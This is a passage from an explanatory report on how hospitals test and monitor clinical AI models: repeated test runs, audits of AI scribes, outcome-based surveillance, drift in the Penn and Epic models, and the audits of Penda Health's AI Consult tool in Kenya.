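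Accuracy can also stay almost level while many individual answers change. Zhou and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment in which they gave the models a true statement for the correct option as well as false ones for the others. Average accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, yet the models switched away from 18.7% of their originally correct answers. Gains on questions they had previously got wrong offset most of this loss. If an update had the same effect, clinicians who had learned the old version's weaknesses would face a new set of errors, and a dashboard showing only accuracy would show almost no change.

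If clinicians add 30 cases because the model got them wrong once, it will get some right next time by luck, and the update will look like an improvement even if it isn't one. Running the finished set on the old version again shortly before the update, and using that result as the baseline, removes most of this bias.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that runs one comparison a month at a 5% significance threshold could get at least one false alarm in up to 46% of years (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the model never changes.

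### Why one run is not enough

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same case can pass on one run and fail on the next. If a case fails one time in ten, the chance of seeing at least one failure in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For a 95% chance, the hospital would need 29 runs.

| How often the case fails | Seen in 1 run | Seen in 3 runs | Seen in 10 runs | Seen in 30 runs |
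|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 2 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 time in 10 | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 1 time in 100 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The Mount Sinai study gives the best idea of how much answers vary. It used 601 cases, 100 from a database of real hospital records and the rest synthetic. It ran them under many combinations of instructions and reminders, producing more than 10 million outputs. In 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, all ten answers fell into the same category. Some of the other groups included both safe and potentially harmful choices.

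That figure could arise in two ways. Every run might have about a 2% chance of departing from the usual answer, since 0.978¹⁰ is about 0.80. Or most cases might be completely stable while about a fifth are close to a coin toss. A hospital could find out which by running its own test cases repeatedly. It could then list any unstable cases and warn staff about them, but it could do little about occasional errors spread across all cases.

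The study is a limited guide to deployed models. Its 501 synthetic cases came from only 50 templates, and the models picked from fixed options instead of writing free text, which could vary more. A group of ten answers could also be perfectly consistent if all ten were the harmful action.

When the hospital runs each case repeatedly, it is better to record the share of runs that pass than to use majority voting. Under majority voting, a case that the model gets right nine times in ten will pass almost every time, although one in ten clinicians with that question would get a wrong answer. For the most dangerous cases, the hospital should require ten passes out of ten. When comparing versions, it should treat the share as one result per case, because ten runs of 200 cases contain much less information than 2,000 different cases. An LLM judge will probably have to grade the 2,000 outputs, with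 clinicians checking a sample.

### Scribes and staged consultations

Ashok Reddy and colleagues used this method to compare products in a study for the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans. They recorded five simulated primary care visits between a real clinician and people trained to play patients, according to the journalist Gianna Melillo. Eleven AI scribes and a group of human clinicians, including pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the recordings, according to UW Medicine (2026). There were 18 human note takers and 30 raters, according to HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026). Six raters scored each note without knowing who had written it.

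The AI notes scored lower on every aspect of quality, including accuracy and thoroughness. The gap was especially large for a visit about acute low back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and AI notes averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. The human note takers worked from a recording in a study, which may have been easier than writing notes at the end of a full clinic and may have raised their scores, but a 23-point gap is hard to explain that way.

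According to NEJM Clinician, two of the visits had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. Each visit concerned a different medical problem, so a low score can't be attributed to the accent or the noise alone. A hospital that wants to know how accents affect its scribe should have actors perform the same script in different accents. It would have to run its own test anyway, because the researchers did not name the vendors.

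Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave the same two simulated recordings to every company that wanted to sell AI scribes to doctors through an approved list, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the results for the 20 approved vendors.

| Error in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
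|---|---|
| Missed key mental health details in at least one of the two tests | 17 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 |
| Missed mental health details, wholly or partly, in both tests | 6 |

The invented content included referrals for therapy, blood tests and a statement that the examination had found no masses. The percentages are shares of vendors, not of notes, so the share of notes that name the wrong drug may not be 60%. A marking key helps evaluators find omissions. In this test they knew what was in the recordings, so they could see that the mental health details were missing.

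Supply Ontario made little use of what its evaluators found. Accuracy counted for 20 of 530 points, about 4% of the score, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could score zero on it and still qualify. After the audit, Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but defended the weights.

Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor general warned that vendors could have processed a recording several times. Any vendor that did would presumably have sent in its best note, so results in clinics could be worse than those in the table. Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the errors came from the selection stage and not from doctors' appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. He is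 right that the tests don't show harm to patients, but Supply Ontario approved the products that made these errors, and doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked their notes. The province could learn whether the products have improved by playing new recordings to the scribes clinics now use.

### A test with 6,234 clinicians

*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* describes the biggest exercise of this general kind. In it, 6,234 US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, helped evaluate more than 307,000 calls with the voice agent Polaris and an earlier prototype. Polaris educates patients, follows up after care and handles administrative tasks, but does not diagnose.

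| Result | Prototype | Polaris 1.0 | Polaris 2.0 | Polaris 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct medical advice | About 80% | 96.79% | 98.75% | 99.38% |
| Wrong advice, potential minor harm | Not given | 1.32% | 0.13% | 0.07% |
| Severe harm concern | Not given | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.00% |

Severe concerns rose between the first two numbered versions even though the share of correct advice also rose, so a hospital using such an agent needs both figures. The rise in severe concerns could be due to chance, depending on how many calls each version received. The final 0.00% is rounded, so it could reflect up to about 50 severe concerns per million calls.

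Hippocratic AI, the company that makes Polaris, ran the exercise. Its internal nurses reviewed the calls that testers flagged and passed some to physicians for a decision, so the company helped decide what counted as an error in its own product. Each call was also unique, which lets testers try things that no case writer would have thought of. But this means the versions were not tested on identical calls, and part of the improvement could come from easier calls or more lenient reviewers. A hospital buying the agent could check by running the same few hundred secret cases of its own on two successive versions.

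### What a pass can and can't tell a hospital

Written cases are simpler than conversations with real patients. The Choosing Wisely scenarios gave the models all the relevant facts in a single message, whereas a real patient may mention a past breast cancer only at the end, or never. The researchers also didn't test whether a model would keep to its advice when an anxious patient insisted on a scan.

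Staged tests can also underestimate how well a system performs in live use. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* reports an average note quality score of 36.2, below the scores from scribes in live use. The researchers had chosen difficult scenarios to stress the technology, and the scribe was not connected to the patient record. Scores on prepared cases are therefore much better for comparing versions than for estimating how many patients will encounter an error.

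Case writers also tend to overlook the same things as the people who designed the tool. Testers of the London GP practice's document tool probably wouldn't have thought to check whether it could turn tonsillitis into diabetes, but a test case for that error is easy to write now that it has happened. Many of the best cases therefore come from patient reports and audits, and a test set that is never updated from them will cover only the problems someone foresaw.

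Even a perfect score doesn't show how people use the output. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, chatbot users in Bean and colleagues' trial often left out relevant conditions that the model had mentioned, and they chose the right course of action less than 44% of the time, no better than the control group. Clinicians may do better than the public, but a hospital would have to watch them use the model to find out. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) propose following errors after a note is signed, into later notes, referrals and orders.

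These are good reasons to use other methods as well, but only test cases both have known right answers and can catch a fault before it reaches patients. A hospital can run a new version in shadow mode, recording its outputs on real cases without showing them to clinicians, but someone must then work out the right answer for each patient. Test cases already have answers, so a comparison can be ready within hours. If the vendor lets the hospital try the new version first and keeps the old one running, the hospital can compare them before switching. If the vendor replaces the model overnight, the next scheduled run will find any fault only after it has reached some patients.

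## Checking predictions and advice against what happened to patients

Unlike with a test case, clinicians often learn the right answer for a real patient only later, when a scan shows a clot or a man the clinic sent home with a headache comes back with a stroke. A hospital can learn more from checking the model's output against these outcomes if the model made a claim that could turn out to be false.

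### Claims and advice

A hospital can check claims such as "this patient will need intensive care within 24 hours" or "this X-ray shows pneumonia". Once it knows which claims were correct, it can calculate sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Language models can make such claims too. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) describes Survprompt, which uses a general language model to estimate how long an individual patient will live. A hospital could compare each estimate with the date of death, although it would have to wait years to check the longer estimates.

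A scribe's note or a drafted reply doesn't predict what will happen to the patient, so the hospital can only check whether admissions after visits with AI-written notes are more common than they would have been without the model. It can't observe what the rate would have been, so it has to estimate it from similar patients or from a group whose clinicians didn't have the model.

Advice is easier to check against outcomes when it makes a specific claim, such as "this dizziness comes from the inner ear." Hardly any outcome could show that "consider a scan if symptoms persist" was wrong. A hospital could make advice easier to check by having the model record its most likely diagnosis and its estimate of urgency in separate fields.

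### From an output to an outcome

The work has six steps, and the hospital has to set up the first of them before launch.

1. Log every output with the patient, the time, the input, the versions of the model and the prompt, and what the clinician did next. Without the version, nobody can tell whether a rise in strokes in May followed an update in April. Li and colleagues recommend audit logs and version tracking for LLM judges as well.
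2. Link each output to later admissions, test results, prescriptions and deaths. Patients who go elsewhere drop out of view. In a year-long count across five health systems, a quarter of the emergency patients who came back went to an unaffiliated hospital. Insurance claims and regional record exchanges can recover some of them.
3. Fix a time window before looking at the results, such as admission within seven days. A short window misses slow harm, and a long one picks up illnesses that have nothing to do with the visit.
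4. Adjudicate the events. Two experts who don't know whether the model was involved decide whether a stroke really occurred and whether it fits the earlier symptoms. A language model can sort the records first, but GPT-4's shifting accuracy on the Chinese follow-up calls suggests that the sorting needs monitoring too.
5. Adjust for case mix, since a clinic that starts to see older patients will have more deaths whatever its model does.
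6. Plot the results over time and mark every known change to the model.

### Observed against expected

Suppose a model advises doctors on which emergency patients can go home, and 2,000 patients leave in one month after the model advises discharge. A risk formula based on earlier patients estimates each patient's chance of an emergency admission within seven days. These chances add up to 20, which is the expected number of admissions. If 29 patients are admitted in that time, the observed-to-expected ratio is 29/20, or 1.45. The 95% interval runs from about 0.97 to 2.08, which barely includes 1, so the excess could be due to chance.

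The expected number depends on what the records contain, so a scribe that writes down more of each patient's long-term illnesses can raise it by making patients look sicker on paper. If admissions stayed at 25 a month, a rise in the expected number from 20 to 25 would lower the ratio from 1.25 to 1.00 even though nobody's health had changed. A hospital judging a scribe should therefore calculate risk from information the scribe doesn't affect, such as age, vital signs and blood tests.

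A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can reveal a small excess that persists for months. Each month the hospital updates a running total:

new total = old total + observed − expected − allowance

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The allowance, commonly set to half the rise the hospital wants to detect, keeps ordinary noise from adding up. Here the expected number is 20 a month, the allowance is 4, and the alarm goes off when the total passes 10.

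| Month | Admissions | Admissions minus 24 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 22 | −2 | 0 |
| February | 18 | −6 | 0 |
| March | 27 | 3 | 3 |
| April | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| May | 28 | 4 | 9 |
| June | 27 | 3 | 12 |

No single month stands out, since chance alone would produce 28 or more admissions in about one month in 19. Four slightly bad months in a row are harder to attribute to chance, and the alarm goes off in June. A lower alarm line would catch problems earlier but produce more false alarms, so hospitals usually choose the line by simulation. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be a wave of flu. If the log shows a vendor update on 1 March, the auditors can start by checking that update.

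A simple before-and-after comparison is weaker still. *Multisite implementation of a workflow-integrated machine learning system* compared patients before and after emergency doctors began to see a tool's predictions about COVID-19. The death rate in the highest-risk group fell from 6.7% to 2.9%, while across all patients the rates of death and of return within 72 hours were similar in both periods. The tool may have saved lives, but COVID-19 treatment was also changing quickly, and there was no comparison group of hospitals without the tool in the later period.

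### Strokes after a reassuring visit

Hospitals can look for missed diagnoses even if the model never stated a probability. Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE) pairs a common symptom with a dangerous disease that doctors sometimes mistake for something harmless. For example, dizziness usually has a harmless cause, often in the inner ear, but sometimes comes from a small stroke. After an untreated small stroke, the risk of a major one is highest in the first 30 days and tapers off by about 90 days. A cluster of strokes soon after visits where patients were told their dizziness was harmless therefore points to missed diagnoses.

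Researchers can run the analysis backward or forward in time. A look-back analysis starts with people who had a stroke and searches for their earlier visits to learn which complaints doctors tend to misread. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (2014) did this with linked emergency and inpatient records from nine US states. A look-forward analysis starts with everyone who was sent home with a harmless diagnosis and counts the strokes that follow, which gives a rate that a hospital can track.

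Suppose 20,000 dizzy patients go home reassured. Forty have a stroke in the first 30 days, and once the rate levels off, about ten have one in each 30-day period. Ten is the background rate, so the other 30 strokes (0.15% of patients) probably reflect missed diagnoses. The hospital should also count heart attacks. If those are also more frequent in the first 30 days, the patients may have been sicker than average.

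To judge a model, the hospital would compare this excess between visits with and without the model's advice, or between two versions of the model. SPADE needs at least 50 to 100 events to be reliable, which means 5,000 visits or more for harms that affect 2% of patients and up to 50,000 for harms that affect 0.2%. One hospital may need several years to collect that many visits, and the vendor will have changed the model by then.

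SPADE also counts only the errors that led to harm. Fewer than one in five people with a small or passing stroke have a major one within 90 days, so for each missed stroke that it finds, doctors probably missed at least four others. Re-examining patients finds more errors. *Vestibular syndromes, diagnosis and diagnostic errors in patients with dizziness* compared the emergency diagnosis with the diagnosis at follow-up for 662 patients. Among patients with a known cause, 18.0% of the emergency diagnoses were wrong, and doctors had at first misdiagnosed 18 of 132 strokes. The cause was still unclear after follow-up in 104 patients, so even this reference standard is incomplete.

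A cheaper approach is to have software search the records for warning signs, such as an unexpected return visit. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* calls these searches electronic triggers. Most of them flag many charts with nothing wrong. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* proposes having a language model extract the diagnoses from the text, then using SPADE to discard cases where the earlier symptom couldn't plausibly have come from the later disease.

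### The Penn model and the missing blood tests

Hospitals have far more experience checking older predictive models than language models. Cancer clinics at the University of Pennsylvania use an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the risk is 10% or more, it prompts doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with the patient. Such a conversation probably has little effect on whether the patient dies in that time, so this model is easier to score than most.

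Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analysed 237,336 appointments in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*. The share that the algorithm marked as high-risk fell by about seven percentage points, from 35.0% before the pandemic to 28.2% in its later months. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* reports this drop as a seven-point decline in how well the algorithm predicted who would die, but its sensitivity for deaths within 180 days fell by more than twice as much, from 58.8% to 42.3%. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

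The cause was probably missing data. The share of appointments with no recent blood tests rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and the share held by video or phone rose from almost none to 26.4%. In the later period, the average predicted risk was 14.0% for appointments with recent tests and 1.5% for those without. Some patients without tests were surely healthier, but overall mortality had barely changed, so the algorithm was apparently giving some sick people low risk scores because they had no recent blood tests.

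The published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), adds that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk, and discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients who die above those who survive. A model can still rank patients fairly well while many of them fall below the 10% threshold, so a hospital that tracked only the ranking would have seen little wrong.

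The hospital could have noticed the fall in flags within weeks, but had to wait six months to learn who had died. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose separate statistical tests for changes in a model's inputs and for losses of accuracy, partly because true outcomes arrive late or not at all. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after launch. Their proposal doesn't cover language models, but a chart summariser can lose its laboratory feed just as easily, and counting missing inputs takes very little work.

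### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of hospitals have used a sepsis warning model from Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. By these figures, about 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

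The usual summary of such results is the AUC, the probability that a patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, while Epic had reported much better results. Much of the gap came from the reference standard. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to define sepsis or its onset. Results also vary between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the original model.

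The time window matters as much as the definition. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of 77,000 patients.

| Predictions included | How often the patient with sepsis had the higher score |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

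The model did well once doctors had begun to test and treat, when they hardly needed a warning. A language model that reads notes can seem useful in the same misleading way even more easily, because the doctor may already have written "worried about sepsis". The log therefore has to record what information the model received and when.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when measured before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. However, the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count result, who made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

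The proportion of false alarms depends on whether one counts patients or scores. With the alert set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the high scores came within four hours of sepsis. A nurse who responds to each high score will therefore see a larger share of false alarms than a manager who counts flagged patients, and will think much less of the model.

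The alert threshold that catches 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few, so each hospital has to check its own outcomes.

### A language model that checks a lung-clot detector

In radiology, a written report usually follows each scan, so a reference standard is available quickly. That may be one reason El Arab and colleagues found so much of the evidence there. The reports are free text, though, so a person or a language model has to read them.

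Aidoc, a company that sells imaging AI, has posted the abstract of a study of 11,999 lung scans from April 2023 to June 2024. A commercial detector marked scans on which it found a clot. A language model labeled each radiologist's report as describing a clot or not, and radiologists reviewed the 373 scans (3.1%) where the label differed from the detector's result. In 111 of these, the detector found a clot but the report didn't mention one. Radiologists hadn't engaged with the detector's result in 29 of the 111, and a second look found four real clots. In the other 262, the report must have mentioned a clot that the detector missed, unless the language model misread it.

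The study defined drift as a disagreement rate that stays outside its usual range for seven days in a row. A fall of two to three percentage points in the detector's specificity would double or triple the disagreements. The hospital could detect this within about three weeks, which an audit of a few hundred scans could not do.

Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond FDA Clearance*, used a similar method at Emory University on 8,966 scans for lung clots and 14,637 for bleeding in the brain. A small Llama 3 model read the reports, and the two detectors together had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92.3%, according to AuntMinnie's *CMIMI*. The team compared these figures with the makers' filings to the FDA, and a hospital could do the same to check whether a product performs as advertised.

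The radiologist's report is the weak point in this check, because if the detector and the radiologist both miss a clot, their results match and nobody looks again. Radiologists who can see the detector's result may also start deferring to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a lung-clot detector in stages. The share of the detector's positive results that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12%. They may have learned when to trust it, but if some of the fall was automation bias, the detector's measured accuracy would have risen even though it was no better at finding clots. Having a few radiologists re-read a random sample of scans without the detector's result would help separate the two explanations.

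### When a good warning looks wrong

If a model flags 1,000 patients and 200 of them would deteriorate under ordinary care, its positive predictive value is 20%. But if doctors respond to the flags and their treatment prevents half of those deteriorations, the hospital will count 100 and conclude that only 10% of the alerts were right. The model's positive predictive value appears to halve because its alerts led to effective treatment, an effect known as the treatment paradox.

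Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, point out that the models that prompt the most effective treatments may look the least accurate after launch. A hospital might switch such a model off or retrain it on the new outcomes. A retrained model would learn that the patients who were flagged and treated did well, and would stop flagging similar patients who still need treatment.

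The opposite can happen when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that reserves palliative radiotherapy for cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours predict early death, but they also respond best to radiotherapy. Put invented numbers on it, with 100 patients in each group:

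| | Alive at 6 months, everyone treated | Alive at 6 months, only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A model's AUC can rise even as twenty more patients die, and the same could happen with survival estimates from language models. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* warns that such predictions could contribute to denial of care by clinicians or insurers. If a patient then dies sooner for lack of treatment, a prediction of short survival will look accurate.

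A change in accuracy can therefore be good or bad, depending on what doctors do with the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which everyone used to get the same care and the model divides patients into two groups. If nobody was treated before and doctors now treat high-risk patients, a falling AUC means the model helped. A rising AUC means the model did harm if everybody was treated before and doctors now withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. They also show that a model with perfect calibration both before and after launch has changed nothing, so it was useless for decisions.

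Scoring the model only on untreated patients doesn't avoid the problem, because the patients doctors don't treat are the ones who look well. If doctors treat 700 of the 1,000 flagged patients, perhaps only 30 of the remaining 300 deteriorate, which again gives 10% instead of 20%.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that untreated patients are still useful for spotting changes if the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. Either the recorded information accounts for every reason doctors treat some of these patients and not others, or the bias stays the same over time. In the example, a steady 10% would then be reassuring and a drop to 5% would be a warning, even though neither figure is the true precision.

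The second condition fails if doctors gradually come to trust the model and treat more of the patients it flags. Feng and colleagues found in simulations that too much trust can delay detection, because few untreated patients are left to learn from if doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk. They tested their version of the CUSUM chart on a calculator for nausea after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the pandemic for a fixed version of the calculator, while a version they kept retraining stayed well calibrated.

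### Patients whose diagnosis nobody checks

A hospital usually learns whether a patient has a disease only if someone tests for it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with a cough have pneumonia. The model flags 80 of the 100, along with 90 of the 900 who don't have it, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors X-ray all 170 flagged patients but only one in ten of the other 830.

| | Pneumonia on X-ray | No pneumonia on X-ray | No X-ray |
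|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 747 |

From the X-rays alone, the model appears to have caught 80 of 82 cases, a sensitivity of 98%, and its specificity appears to be 81 out of 171, or 47%. Because of selective verification, the sensitivity estimate is much too high and the specificity estimate much too low, and more data collected the same way won't correct either one.

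If the doctors chose the 83 unflagged patients at random, the hospital can multiply their results by ten to get the right answer, 80 cases out of 100. In practice, doctors choose patients who look ill, so the hospital also has to test a small random sample. This means X-raying people who probably don't need it, which is hard to justify if the test carries real risk. Phoning patients a week later is cheaper and safer, but the results are less certain.

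A model that wrongly reassures patients may appear safe because some of them go to another hospital or die at home instead of coming back. Linking patient records to death registers identifies the deaths, but often months late.

### Slow and rare outcomes

The outcomes that matter most are also the hardest to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious events from 2.0% to 1.6%, at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital needs about 17,300 patients in each group:

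n = 7.85 × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.016 × 0.984) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. Because patients of the same doctor resemble one another, the sample also needs the adjustment used for the audits. With 200 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.005, this roughly doubles the required sample, to 34,500 patients per group. A clinic with 1,000 eligible visits a month in each group would need almost three years to reach it.

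The AUC, a standard score, can be misleading when outcomes are rare. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, about 1% of surgical patients died. When the pandemic changed the mix of patients, the AUC of some models barely moved, but the trade-off between predicting deaths and raising false alarms became much worse. For rare events, hospitals should therefore report how many flags were right and how many events the model missed, as well as the AUC.

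### Shadow mode, holdouts and staggered rollouts

Shadow mode removes the treatment paradox, because output that nobody sees can't change what happens to the patient. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study kept Epic's old sepsis model running silently after they switched to the new one, which let them score both models on the same patients. The old model's AUC was 0.65 to 0.84. The comparison may have slightly favored the old model, since only the new model's alerts could prompt treatment that prevented sepsis. Li and colleagues suggest using shadow mode for LLM judges too, because most of the evidence on them comes from archived cases.

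While a model's output is hidden from clinicians, patients get no benefit from it and the hospital learns nothing about how clinicians would use it. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if the output contains an urgent warning that clinicians have missed. Showing the warning to a doctor means that case can no longer be used to evaluate the model, but few ethics committees would accept ignoring it.

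A randomised holdout keeps part of this advantage after launch. The hospital shows the alert for most flagged patients and withholds it for a random few. In the earlier example, it might withhold 100 of the 1,000 alerts. About 20 of those 100 patients deteriorate, so the model's real precision is about 20%. Of the 900 patients whose alerts are shown, 90 (10%) deteriorate. The ten-point difference is the estimated benefit of showing the alert, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 18 points.

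The holdout also harms some patients, since about ten of the 100 deteriorate who would not have if their doctors had seen the flag. This is hard to justify once the benefit is clear, but easier when nobody knows whether the alert helps or when staff can't respond to every alert anyway. For a model that gives advice, the hospital can randomise which clinicians have access to it, as Penda Health did in its trial in Kenya. Doctors may still apply habits they learned from the model to patients they see without it, which would make the model's effect look smaller.

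Hospitals that plan to give every clinic the model can at least randomise the order in which clinics get it. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* describes such a trial of the Penn mortality algorithm. After four weeks of usual care, groups of clinics started the programme in random order at four-week intervals, and all nine clinics had it by week 17. Clinics still waiting served as the comparison for those that had started. The programme also included weekly emails that compared doctors with their peers, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the predictions.

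In a staggered rollout, no clinic goes without the model for long, but there is no comparison group once the last clinic has started. If the vendor changes the model in week ten, the early and late clinics will have used different versions for much of the trial. Balcarcel and colleagues similarly object that randomised trials can take so long that the model is out of date when the results appear. They also describe models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. These avoid some of the feedback, but they need very good data, ideally from trials, and strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others.

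Hospitals can get answers faster by tracking intermediate outcomes, which are events that can lead to harm, such as a wrong prescription or a delayed scan. If the model reduces wrong treatment decisions from 20% to 16%, the same proportional fall as before, the hospital needs about 1,450 patients per group to detect the difference, instead of 17,300. It is also much easier to link a wrong prescription to a particular note than to link a death to one.

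An intermediate outcome can improve without patients getting healthier. Doctors may order more of the recommended tests without finding more disease, or find disease that would never have caused harm. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study, radiologists came to accept far more of the detector's results, yet mortality did not change. An intermediate outcome is therefore most useful when trials have shown that it affects health, as with giving antibiotics promptly in septic shock. Without such evidence, the hospital still has to count deaths and admissions, even if recording enough of them takes years.

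## One model measured three ways: Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Researchers have studied its language model with patient calls and surveys, physician reviews of records, and a randomised trial that followed patients for two weeks. The physicians found that the records were clearly better, but patients noticed no difference, and the trial could not show that fewer people stayed ill.

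Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most of these patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree, and who often has no senior colleague to ask.

### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, is built into the patient record and checks the clinician's work during the visit. When the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or medication list, the software sends the notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt contains a summary of clinical guidelines, details of Penda's setting and sample answers. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

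Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious problem, such as missing vital signs, and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave their decision unchanged.

Penda took months to get the details right, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Early prompts raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that threshold. The first design had no green tick, so clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way. Penda discovered only by watching clinicians at work that the alerts often came too late to be useful, and it then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

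Penda's main measure of use is the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last check of at least one section was red. If the clinician fixes the problem, the software checks again and the colour usually changes. Penda ran the tool in shadow mode for clinicians without access to calculate the same rate for them.

### Two audits of the first version

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases, one of which had too little documentation to judge. The team rated 64 of the outputs outstanding and none harmful.

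*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result from an outside panel of Kenyan physicians, who reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged that 99% of the outputs followed local guidelines, but also that 115 (7.8%) contained actively harmful advice, including 37 that they called major safety concerns. The physicians found invented or inaccurate content in 50 outputs. In one, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

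Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the audits. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful outputs about one time in 3,000. The two teams probably defined harm differently. The outside panel, for example, counted the omission of a dangerous possible diagnosis as harmful. If Penda's team counted only what the panel called major concerns (2.5% of outputs), it would have had about an 8% chance of finding none. The panel's count is also uncertain, because one physician accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

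In 67 of the 115 cases, the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final note. Clinicians also continued with a risky plan in 362 cases where the model had given helpful guidance. Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. That contrast may be exaggerated. When the researchers rechecked the major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. In such a case, the note would be the same whether the clinician followed the advice or ignored it.

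Penda's quality team searched the follow-up records and safety reports for these patients and found no resulting harm.

### Fewer errors in the records

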